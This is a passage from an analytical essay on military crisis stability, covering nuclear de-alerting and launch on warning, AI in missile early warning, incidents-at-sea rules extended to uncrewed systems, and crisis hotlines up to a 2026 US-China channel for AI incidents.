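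One encouraging precedent came in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar steps. They did this without a treaty or inspections. Bush's decision was easier because the Minuteman IIs were due for retirement.

Taking only some missiles off alert might achieve little. Podvig modelled American and Russian first strikes on each other, using the forces of 2005 and then a hypothetical 500 alert warheads each. Fewer Russian missiles survived with the smaller forces. If Russian commanders wanted launch on warning because they feared a disarming strike, the reduction would give them no reason to abandon it.

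The best-known agreement of this kind is the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents. In it, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin took the much easier step of promising to detarget their strategic missiles by 30 May 1994. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States carried this out by keeping no target data in three of its four missile types and pointing the older Minuteman III, whose computer needed a constant reference, at the open ocean.

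Crews could restore the targets in seconds to minutes. Neither side could check the other's missile computers, and The Moscow Times reported that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the new settings. Russian commanders said publicly that the change had not reduced their readiness, which suggests they had given up little.

Supporters of the detargeting pledge argued that a missile launched by accident would fall in the sea. Blair disputed this, saying that Russian missiles would automatically return to their old targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). The pledge had some value as a sign of better relations, but it imposed almost no minimum decision time. It also could not prevent a mistaken launch on warning, because a president who orders a launch also orders the targets.

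### The race to re-alert

The main objection to serious de-alerting is that, although it removes the risk of a hasty launch in ordinary times, it gives rivals a reason to race to restore their missiles in a crisis. Suppose States A and B have both disabled their land-based missiles so that each needs 24 hours to restore them. During a crisis, A suspects that B has started restoring its missiles. If B finishes six hours earlier than A, then for six hours B can fire its land-based missiles and A cannot fire back with its own. A therefore has a reason to start at once, even if it doesn't want to attack, and to B this work looks like preparation for a first strike.

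Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* argues that present forces are already prone to "break-neck re-alerting" in a crisis, and that planners could design de-alerted forces to reduce the danger. The first claim is convincing, because Podvig describes Soviet planning as depending on a period of tension in which to disperse submarines and mobile launchers and move leaders into bunkers. It is harder to say how planners could make re-alerting safer, particularly if one side can restore its missiles to alert faster than the other.

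Another reply is that winning the race might gain a state very little. If A has submarines hidden at sea, it could still retaliate despite B's six-hour lead. The Union of Concerned Scientists relies on this argument, which is a good one for the United States but weaker for a state that keeps most of its warheads in silos or its submarines in port.

Podvig proposes keeping entire nuclear forces off alert most of the time and deliberately making this impossible to verify. A disabled missile cannot launch by mistake, even if no other country knows it is disabled. If governments can take missiles on and off alert in secret, an attacker cannot tell when the other side is unready and has to assume that all of the other side's missiles could fire. Secrecy also avoids a race to put missiles back on alert, because neither side can see the other doing it. He would also have governments regularly return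 the missiles to alert for practice. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, makes a similar argument about a promise not to launch on warning, saying that uncertainty about whether a state is keeping the promise helps to deter an attack on it.

The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2005) doubted that anyone could keep the re-alerting secret. If the other side noticed, the crisis could worsen, and hiding it would mean reducing the openness the two countries had built up. The blog also considered suspicion a greater danger in a crisis than a deliberate plan to attack.

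Satellites have improved a great deal since 2005, so any measure that brings trucks to a silo is probably harder to keep secret now. A hidden switch or a software lock might still work. Podvig is right that a state can protect itself against its own false alarms without anyone else's cooperation. But his method is an awkward model for an agreement between rivals, because a minimum decision time that binds both sides is supposed to reassure each about the other, which his method does not do.

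### The United States, Russia and China today

The United States has kept the option of prompt launch. In 2018 Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide, a compromise with the Senate after the House of Representatives had wanted the study to cover a smaller role for launching under attack. The resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), recommended better-prepared advisers, better warning, and forces and communications more likely to survive an attack. It advised against giving up prompt launch, on the grounds that the option complicates an adversary's planning and might be needed in an extreme case. The Pentagon is now renewing its nuclear communications systems, and a Congressional Research Service briefing cites an estimated cost of $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

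Russia has moved towards launch on warning, at least in its published doctrine. In 2020 it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data about ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft as well as missiles. Podvig suspects that the actual procedure still resembles the Soviet one, which involved issuing a preliminary command and waiting for explosions, and that the wording may be meant partly to worry an attacker. The broader 2024 trigger is still a concern, because aircraft fly many missions that are not nuclear attacks.

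China's change in nuclear posture may matter most. For decades it kept a small force, stored most warheads apart from their missiles and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In effect, it practised the strictest form of de-alerting without an agreement. The US Defense Department's 2025 report on China's military power describes a shift towards "early warning counterstrike", which means launching a counterattack on warning, before the enemy's first strike detonates. The department estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. It also says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three or four minutes, roughly the American pace in Blair's timeline.

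These assessments come from a rival, and China has not published its launch procedures. But building hundreds of silos that satellites can see makes more sense if China can launch the missiles before an attack arrives. AI Frontiers puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, against 3,700 for the United States, so Chinese planners have reason to worry about a first strike followed by missile defences that intercept whatever survives. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) notes that Beijing refuses to negotiate about numbers and is concerned about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. A limit on decision speed would not require China to discuss numbers, but China would have to give up a capability it has only just paid for.

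### What AI could add to early warning

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their understanding leaves governments free to use AI in the warning systems that inform such a decision. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several possible uses. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or recognise that a sensor was failing. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

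Blair's timeline limits how much time AI could save. Software cannot detect a launch before it happens or make a rocket rise above a radar's horizon sooner. AI could most obviously save time in the three minutes between detection and the crews' first report. Even if it eliminated those minutes and every later step moved forward, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven, and would still be waiting for the radars. Getting people onto a call takes most of the next five minutes. As Amoroso and colleagues warned, officers might spend the saved minutes checking the software's answer.

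AI could help more by improving accuracy than by saving time, and past false alarms give a rough idea of where. In 1995, a system that matched radar tracks against announced launches could have cleared up the confusion almost at once. AI might also have helped in 1983, although training data tend to lack rare conditions such as the unusual lighting involved. In June 1980, the fault was in the link between NORAD and the other command posts, so an AI examining sensor data would have found nothing wrong. The simulated attack of November 1979 would probably have fooled a pattern-recognition system, since its designers had built it to look real. Officers were able to dismiss it without AI because independent sensors had detected nothing.

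Messmer worries most about the lack of data from real nuclear crises, which makes it hard to know how a model trained on peacetime signals would behave in one. Podvig raised a related problem in 2006, when he argued against helping Russia repair its warning network. Operators who distrust a system question its alarms, as Petrov did, and an upgrade could increase their trust more than it improved the equipment. For this reason, he thought the highly regarded American system might be more likely than Russia's to cause a mistaken launch, even though it produced fewer serious errors. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the same concern applies to AI. If software removed 99 of every 100 false tracks, officers on duty would get much less practice at questioning the ones that remained.

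### What a state needs before it can wait

A government can safely delay a nuclear response only if enough of its forces, and its means of commanding them, would survive a first strike. American submarines at sea meet the first condition. In Blair's timeline, they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads have already landed, so a ten-minute minimum decision time would not reduce what they could do. The United States would lose part of its silo force because of the delay, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much those missiles add to what the submarines can do.

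Submarines are of little use in retaliation if nobody with authority can reach them, and Chambers and colleagues identified losing contact with the forces as something that could pressure the president to launch early. The Soviet Union prepared to lose both launchers and communications. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. To get the order through, engineers built Perimeter, a system of rockets that could transmit launch commands directly to the silos. If the leaders had sent a preliminary command and then died, a reserve command post could order retaliation once it had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the central command.

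This allowed Soviet leaders to wait, but it created the risk that a few officers in a bunker would have to order a nuclear strike with the help of a partly automatic system. Soviet officials also discussed a fully automatic version. According to Podvig, the leadership did not give it enough support, and the system never operated in that mode.

A nuclear force can deter an attack even if its survival is not certain. For decades, China relied on a small number of missiles and had no ability to launch on warning, trusting that an attacker could never be sure of destroying them all. AI could weaken this protection if it helped an attacker track mobile launchers or submarines. A state that lost confidence in its hidden forces would have more reason to launch early, even if its own software gave its leaders more time to decide.

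## Incidents-at-sea agreements and their extension to uncrewed systems

A ship's captain may have even less time to decide than a president facing a nuclear attack. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers five kilometres in about 20 seconds, in which the captain must judge whether it is attacking or showing off. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to make such moments rarer. Their agreement bans much of the behaviour that would force a captain to decide quickly, but it sets no minimum decision time for opening fire.

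### What the 1972 agreement requires

During the 1960s, Soviet and American ships bumped each other, aircraft flew low over ships, and crews practised attacks on the other side's vessels. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the destroyer was keeping them away from a carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber that had been making close passes of another carrier, the USS Essex, crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes both cases.

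The United States had already proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, which they kept largely free of politics, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow four years to the day after the bomber crashed.

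Under the agreement, ships of the two navies must stay well clear of each other. They must not hinder the other side's formations, or any of its ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may follow the other side's vessels to watch them, but not so closely that it risks a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

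The ban on simulated attacks relieves the most pressure on a captain. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, describes a simulated attack as aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons at the other side. A captain who sees a launcher swing towards the ship can't tell whether it's a drill or an attack. If neither navy aims weapons for practice, a captain who sees none aimed has better reason to wait.

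Crews must also tell each other what they are doing by flag, light or radio, using the international signal code and a supplementary code that the two countries adopted in 1974. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. This is the only interval the agreement sets before a military act, and it applies to activities planned in advance, as do the notification treaties for missile tests and land exercises.

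After an incident, the two navies deal with each other directly. An American ship reports it promptly so that the head of the US Navy can raise it with the naval attaché at the Russian embassy. Under the US Navy's instruction, these exchanges are not diplomatic protests. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, and the two navies discuss the reports at an annual review.

### How much it reduced incidents

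The usual figure is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes it from a 2009 article by a retired American admiral and doesn't say what counted as an incident. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, also reports a substantial drop over the first decade. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book on the subject, Bogart says the book lists over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. That is only about seven a year, so either the decline continued for a long time or the two counts use different definitions.

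Some of the decline would probably have happened without the agreement. According to a 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article, Winkler traces the earlier incidents to the Soviet naval build-up, the Vietnam War and the closeness of the two fleets. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, within the two years in which the count is supposed to have fallen, and relations between the governments were also improving. States also tend to negotiate such agreements when incidents are at their worst, so numbers would often fall afterwards even if the rules had no effect.

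The years after 1979 are a better test, because relations had deteriorated badly. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviet Union might then claim the agreement had been breached and needed renegotiating, and that the review was the place to raise such complaints. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the American delegation went to Moscow as planned but declined the more lavish hospitality.

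In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then obstructed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out", "and they did". This is better evidence than the annual counts because the harassment stopped after a specific complaint, at one of the worst points of the Cold War, although the account is one side's recollection.

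The agreement did not prevent every dangerous encounter. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but this happened in Soviet territorial waters, where the agreement doesn't apply. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, where the rules did apply. Even so, the U.S. and Russian navies were still holding their annual review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Eleven other NATO members had also signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

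### Why it worked, and whether decision speed is similar

When a ship cuts across another's bow, the other ship's crew can film it. The US Navy's instruction calls clear video "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation", and both navies could argue over the same footage at the review. But a crew cannot film how long an officer on another ship takes to approve a shot.

The rules also did not weaken either side's combat power, because keeping ships apart in peacetime does not make them less able to fight in a war. The Soviet Navy even benefited, since regular meetings with the Americans raised its standing above that of the other Soviet services. But a ship that waits before firing could be lost if the approaching aircraft really is attacking.

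The negotiators also left out fixed distances. The Soviet side wanted them, but the US Navy insisted on the ordinary rules of navigation, and the Soviets gave way when promised that the two sides could revisit the question. They never settled it, and in 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement specified no distance of approach. According to the Naval Institute article, fixed distances may now be practical because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure.

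A vague rule works fairly well for distance, because two crews passing 20 metres apart can both see that they are not "well clear". A rule that captains must take "due time" before firing would mean very little, because the other side could not recognise a violation. An agreement on decision speed therefore seems to need a numerical limit of the kind the 1972 negotiators avoided.

Incidents-at-sea agreements may be useful because they can give commanders more time indirectly. If aircraft stay farther from ships, a captain can wait longer before deciding whether to fire, without having promised to do so. States could apply the same method to uncrewed systems by agreeing how close these systems may come and what they must not do.

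### The US-China versions

In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime agreement that borrowed many of the 1972 provisions, including the annual consultations. American officials avoided the words "incidents at sea" because of their Cold War associations. The agreement also left out the signalling system, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days.

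In 2014, twenty-one countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a non-binding set of rules for how naval ships and aircraft should behave and communicate when they meet. The United States and China agreed on bilateral rules of behaviour the same year and added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Under these rules, commanders should avoid acts such as shining a laser at the other side's personnel.

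Dangerous encounters have continued. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese warships have risked collision with American ships several times, and cites near misses in the South China Sea in 2018 and the Taiwan Strait in 2023. A list of incidents can't show whether there would have been more without the rules, but this one includes nothing like the Soviet Navy's response to the 1983 complaint.

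Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon on the 1998 negotiations, argued in 2012 against a US-China copy of the 1972 agreement. Some of his reasons are now outdated, such as the claim that China's navy was too weak to deserve equal treatment, but others hold up better. The two countries disagree about whether foreign forces may gather intelligence in the 200-nautical-mile economic zone off China's coast. And between 2005 and 2009, ships and aircraft of China's fisheries and oceanographic agencies did most of the harassing, so rules for navies would not have covered them. In March 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the sonar cable of the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, then stopped in its path.

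Shugart (2024), a retired US submarine officer who worked on the CNAS report, believes Chinese officials deliberately make encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near China (*Uncrewed but Confident*). The Soviet and American navies, by contrast, both came to see their games of chicken as foolish. If one side finds the danger useful, the two sides have much less shared interest in an agreement to reduce it. This is an American reading of Chinese motives, though, and in 2020 a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, publicly called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

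### Rules for uncrewed systems

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea after Russian aircraft had dumped fuel on it and flown in front of it. The drone was lost. Shugart argues that this behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. CNAS doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision, because the harassment was deliberate. Both points seem right. A rule covering drones would still have given the United States a clearer complaint to bring to the annual review.

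The Asian rules have similar gaps. Shugart finds that the definitions of a warship in CUES and the 2014 US-China rules appear to exclude uncrewed ships. The 2014 rules protect people on a ship's bridge from bright lights but do not cover blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. Uncrewed vessels may also lack radios for the usual frequencies.

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for machines that operate for long periods without human direction. They worried that if an autonomous vessel opened fire, the other side would not know whether a government had meant it to, and that if the vessel had lost contact, its own commanders could not call it back. The agreement would include rules of behaviour, information about deployments in disputed areas, and a military channel for questions. Its main attraction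 is that other states can watch how a drone behaves even though they can't inspect its code.

Horowitz and Scharre discuss a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system fires only if someone has fired at it. This rule regulates the order of events rather than their timing, so no one has to measure decision times. It would be very dangerous for crewed warships because, as CNAS points out, the side that first attacks effectively in missile combat at sea usually wins. If an uncrewed vessel waits and is destroyed, its owner loses money but no lives, which makes the posture easier to accept. Horowitz and Scharre still expected some states to be tempted to break the rules, as states did in the First World War, when submarines could not follow the old rules on stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

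The 2024 CNAS report turns the idea into steps. The United States and its partners would first declare that they will apply the existing rules to uncrewed systems. Washington would then negotiate small amendments with China, followed by a fuller set of measures:

- working radio frequencies for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft
- no blinding of an uncrewed craft's navigation sensors or interference with its control links
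- safe flying by uncrewed aircraft near other aircraft
- no nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines

Either side could suspend any of these at any time, except the nuclear ban. The report also recommends a way to signal that a craft is out of control, and possible zones that armed uncrewed systems would stay out of.

None of these measures sets a minimum decision time. CNAS prefers rules about things outsiders can check, such as where a drone is, how it moves and what it broadcasts. The things it says they cannot readily check include a drone's programmed rules for using force and whether a person is controlling it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account by a participant in a CNAS workshop that the charity helped fund, explains that remote control and autonomy differ mainly in software, which nobody can see from a distance.

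Workshop participants tested the proposals in a scenario set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States had sent forces to support the Philippines, and both had deployed large numbers of uncrewed systems. Groups played out the crisis with different measures already in place.

Shugart concludes from the exercise that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. Governments might set them aside because drones let them pressure an opponent without killing anyone. Shooting one down can be a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, more forceful than a protest but less dangerous than sinking a ship. The participants still thought the United States should adopt the rules even if China did not, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart's reasons were that the American military would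 probably program its drones that way anyway, and that predictable behaviour by one side still prevents some accidents.

It was a single exercise, and the Founders Pledge account lists no Chinese officials among the participants, so the result is better evidence of how American experts expect a crisis to unfold than of what Beijing would do. But the finding about crises fits the history of the Vienna Document, which failed when Russia wanted surprise. Such rules are probably useful mainly for preventing the collision that would start a crisis.

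### A drone approaches a warship

Suppose States A and B agree that a warship must broadcast a warning before firing at an approaching drone, and must then wait 30 seconds unless the drone releases a weapon. One of B's drones flies towards A's destroyer at 100 metres per second. The destroyer sends the warning when the drone is six kilometres away. The destroyer's missile needs ten seconds to reach the drone, and the captain wants to hit it at least one kilometre from the ship.

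| Seconds after warning | Event | What A can record | What B can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Destroyer broadcasts the warning | Radar track and time of broadcast | Drone's position, and the warning if its radio picks it up |
| 10 | A's software recommends firing | The recommendation | Nothing |
| 20 | An officer approves | The approval | Nothing |
| 32 | Destroyer fires | Time of launch | The launch, if a camera catches it |
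| 42 | Missile hits the drone | The hit on radar | Loss of the drone's signal |

The last useful moment to fire is 40 seconds after the warning, so the rule leaves the captain ten seconds to spare. If the drone flew twice as fast, that moment would come after 15 seconds, and the drone would reach the ship just as the wait ended. To keep the ten-second margin, the destroyer would have to send its warning when the faster drone was at least nine kilometres away. A fixed wait therefore suits slow drones much better than fast ones.

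B can check this rule far more easily than one requiring an hour's deliberation in a command post, because both the warning and the shot happen in the open. But if A fired after only 22 seconds, B would lose the drone's signal at 32 seconds and, without a camera image of the launch, might believe that A had waited. B might also miss the warning because of jamming or a radio set to the wrong frequency, and then accuse A of firing without one. Agreed frequencies and synchronised clocks would help, and the two navies could compare recordings at an annual review.

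B could not learn from the recording how A reached its decision, because it would look the same whether an officer had thought hard for 30 seconds or software had counted to 30 and fired. A would not know whether B's drone had a human pilot who had heard the warning and could turn away, or whether the drone was carrying explosives inside its hull.

Because ships rarely shoot at drones, B would also get few chances to see whether A obeys the rule. Under the 1972 agreement, each crew could see whether the other was keeping its distance whenever their ships met. B could test A's compliance by flying drones towards A's ships, but that would create the encounters the rule is supposed to make safer.

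## Crisis hotlines and the 2026 US-China channel for AI incidents

The captain in the last example had 40 seconds and no way to ask B's navy what its drone was doing. A hotline, a permanent connection between two governments or armed forces, exists for such questions. It lets a government use the time it has to find out what the other side intends, but it doesn't make anyone wait, so it helps only if the answer arrives before the government must decide.

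### Slow messages in 1962 and the first hotline

On 26 October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a letter of roughly 3,000 words suggesting a way to end the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officials delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 9.43 a.m. Washington time. The embassy had to translate, encode and transmit it in sections, and the last section reached the State Department after 9 p.m., almost twelve hours later. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms.

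Soviet diplomats in Washington had similar trouble. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his coded telegrams, and that the embassy could only hope he rode straight back to the office. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on the radio to save time.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link for emergencies, which opened that August. Each side promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Neither promised to reply, or to hold back its forces while a message was on its way.

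The link used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Text is easier to translate accurately than speech, and it gives a leader time to think before answering. At 66 words a minute, the link would have taken about 45 minutes to send Khrushchev's letter. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The cable was fairly easy to break, and a bulldozer in Denmark and a farmer's plough in Finland both broke it.

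Later upgrades mostly fixed that weakness. The two countries agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which started working in 1978. Fax machines followed in 1986, and email and chat in 2008. Operators test the connection every hour, traditionally by sending passages of literature, so both ends always have someone on duty.

### What the hotline did in 1967 and 1973

The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, began arriving shortly before 8 a.m. Washington time. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so the duty officer called the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had to arrange a connection to the White House. President Johnson's reply went out about an hour after Kosygin's message arrived.

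The leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. This was one of the most useful messages, and it needed no answer. Without it, Soviet officers who saw the aircraft on radar might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

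Two days later Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that Israel was about to stop, but he also moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. It is hard to say whether the reassurance sent over the hotline or the threat posed by the fleet mattered more.

During the October 1973 war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was violating a ceasefire. On 24 October he threatened to send Soviet troops, but he sent that letter through his embassy, and Dobrynin read it to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, over an ordinary telephone. Kissinger and other officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide before midnight. Their written answer did not reach the Soviet embassy until almost six the next morning. Soviet leaders therefore had to interpret the alert for several hours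 without an explanation, although the hotline was working.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987, took over much of the routine traffic. Their staff exchange notifications in fixed formats without needing to involve leaders. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived without difficulty, but Russia was not obliged to act on it and sent a noncommittal reply. This is probably the closest precedent for a channel about AI incidents.

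### How long a question and an answer take

The round trip has four parts: reaching the right person (*a*), translating the question (*t*), finding out what happened and agreeing what to say (*c*), and translating and sending the reply (*r*). The caller then needs some time, *d*, to act on the answer. A hotline can help with a decision only if

*W* > *a* + *t* + *c* + *r* + *d*,

where *W* is the decision window. The figures below are invented, but the total for leaders is close to what Johnson and Kosygin needed in June 1967.

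| Step | Leaders (minutes) | Military duty officers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the right person | 15 | 1 |
| Translate the question | 5 | 1 |
| Find out what happened and agree what to say | 25 | 3 |
| Translate and send the reply | 15 | 1 |
| **Total** | **60** | **6** |

A president with seven minutes to decide whether to launch on warning cannot wait an hour for an answer over a hotline. The duty officers might just manage to exchange messages in time, but the president would have only a minute left to decide, and a government that had launched missiles would deny it. An answer is more useful when the caller can check it. If Norwegian officers had been able to tell the Russian radar crew in 1995 that the rocket was the one Norway had earlier notified Russia about, the crew could have looked for the notice.

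Neither link helps a captain who has 40 seconds to decide. But suppose the destroyer's crew detects the drone at 50 kilometres and asks about it immediately. At 100 metres per second, the drone takes eight minutes to come within two kilometres, where the captain has to fire. The duty officers' exchange takes six of those minutes, leaving two. Much of a hotline's value therefore depends on how early someone uses it.

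The times in the duty officers' column also apply only if the officers may answer without asking permission. If B's officer needs 20 minutes to get a superior's approval, the total rises to 26 minutes, and the drone is long past the ship. Besides buying a faster line, an armed force therefore has to authorize a fairly junior officer to speak to a rival.

A minimum decision time could give rival states time to use a hotline before a strike. In one hour, leaders could complete one exchange but would have no time to think about the answer, so they would probably need two. Duty officers could complete several exchanges within an hour. The delay would be useful mainly when a state is considering a response to something the other side appears to have done, since a government planning a surprise attack has no reason to call its target.

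AI could save minutes on translation but may add to the time it takes to find out what happened. A commander can ask a human pilot why they flew too close to a ship, but if an autonomous drone does it, the duty officer may have to wait for engineers to examine its software. Until then, the most useful answer might be that nobody ordered the manoeuvre and nobody yet knows the cause, although a suspicious rival would find that hard to believe.

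Better equipment can keep the connection open during a war or a cyberattack, but it can't make a government answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, proposes a system called CATALINK, which would give several governments simple messaging devices that don't depend on the ordinary internet. Messages could travel by more than one route, which would help if a cable were cut or a network hacked. Governments could also inspect the open-source code for hidden access.

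### American calls that China did not answer

The United States and China agreed on a link between their presidents in 1998, but it made little difference when their aircraft collided near Hainan Island in April 2001. By American accounts, the US embassy in Beijing spent about twelve hours trying to get a response from senior Chinese officials while China already held the American crew. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

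The two defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008, and in 2015 they agreed on procedures for using it in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

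China had already cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, and the American commander in the Pacific held a video call with his Chinese counterpart in September 2024.

Chinese officials have at least three plausible reasons for treating such links differently. First, some officials have reportedly compared crisis communications to a seatbelt that encourages a reckless driver to go faster. In their view, American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating close to China, and a reliable hotline would make those operations safer. This fits Shugart's suspicion that China finds the risk useful. Second, silence can serve as a protest, as it did in 2022. Third, Chinese officers have little freedom to speak before the political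 leadership settles on a position, so whoever answers a call in the first hour of a crisis may not be allowed to say anything.

The last explanation is the easiest to sympathise with, because an officer who guesses wrong could make a crisis worse. It also suggests that approving a short list of replies in advance might help more than adding another hotline. One such reply could be "We have received your message and are checking", which commits nobody to much.

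China does not always refuse American calls. In October 2020 and January 2021 the top American general, Mark Milley, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming. China wanted that reassurance, whereas the Americans were calling about a collision in 2001 and a shootdown in 2023, for which each side blamed the other. An AI incident could lead to either kind of call.

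### The September 2026 agreement

China appears to have wanted talks on AI at least as much as the United States did. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the Chinese government announced a bilateral AI dialogue, while Washington at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. The two sides discussed AI in September during their trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

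Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists three relevant results. The two governments would establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

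The White House fact sheet describes the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". It also states that both sides agreed to use this term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese summary uses "AI" throughout. The different names may not matter, but the two governments will need a common definition of an incident, and they have apparently not agreed on a name for the technology.

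The military memorandum is a promise to reach an agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, called the Chinese statement light on details. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on military dialogue and working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable. That would improve on links that stop working when relations are bad, but the 2015 procedures had much the same purpose, and China still did not answer Austin's call.

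The AI channel was still largely undefined in the autumn. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would report. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account belonging to Chinese state television, called on the two governments to decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what should happen if one fails to report.

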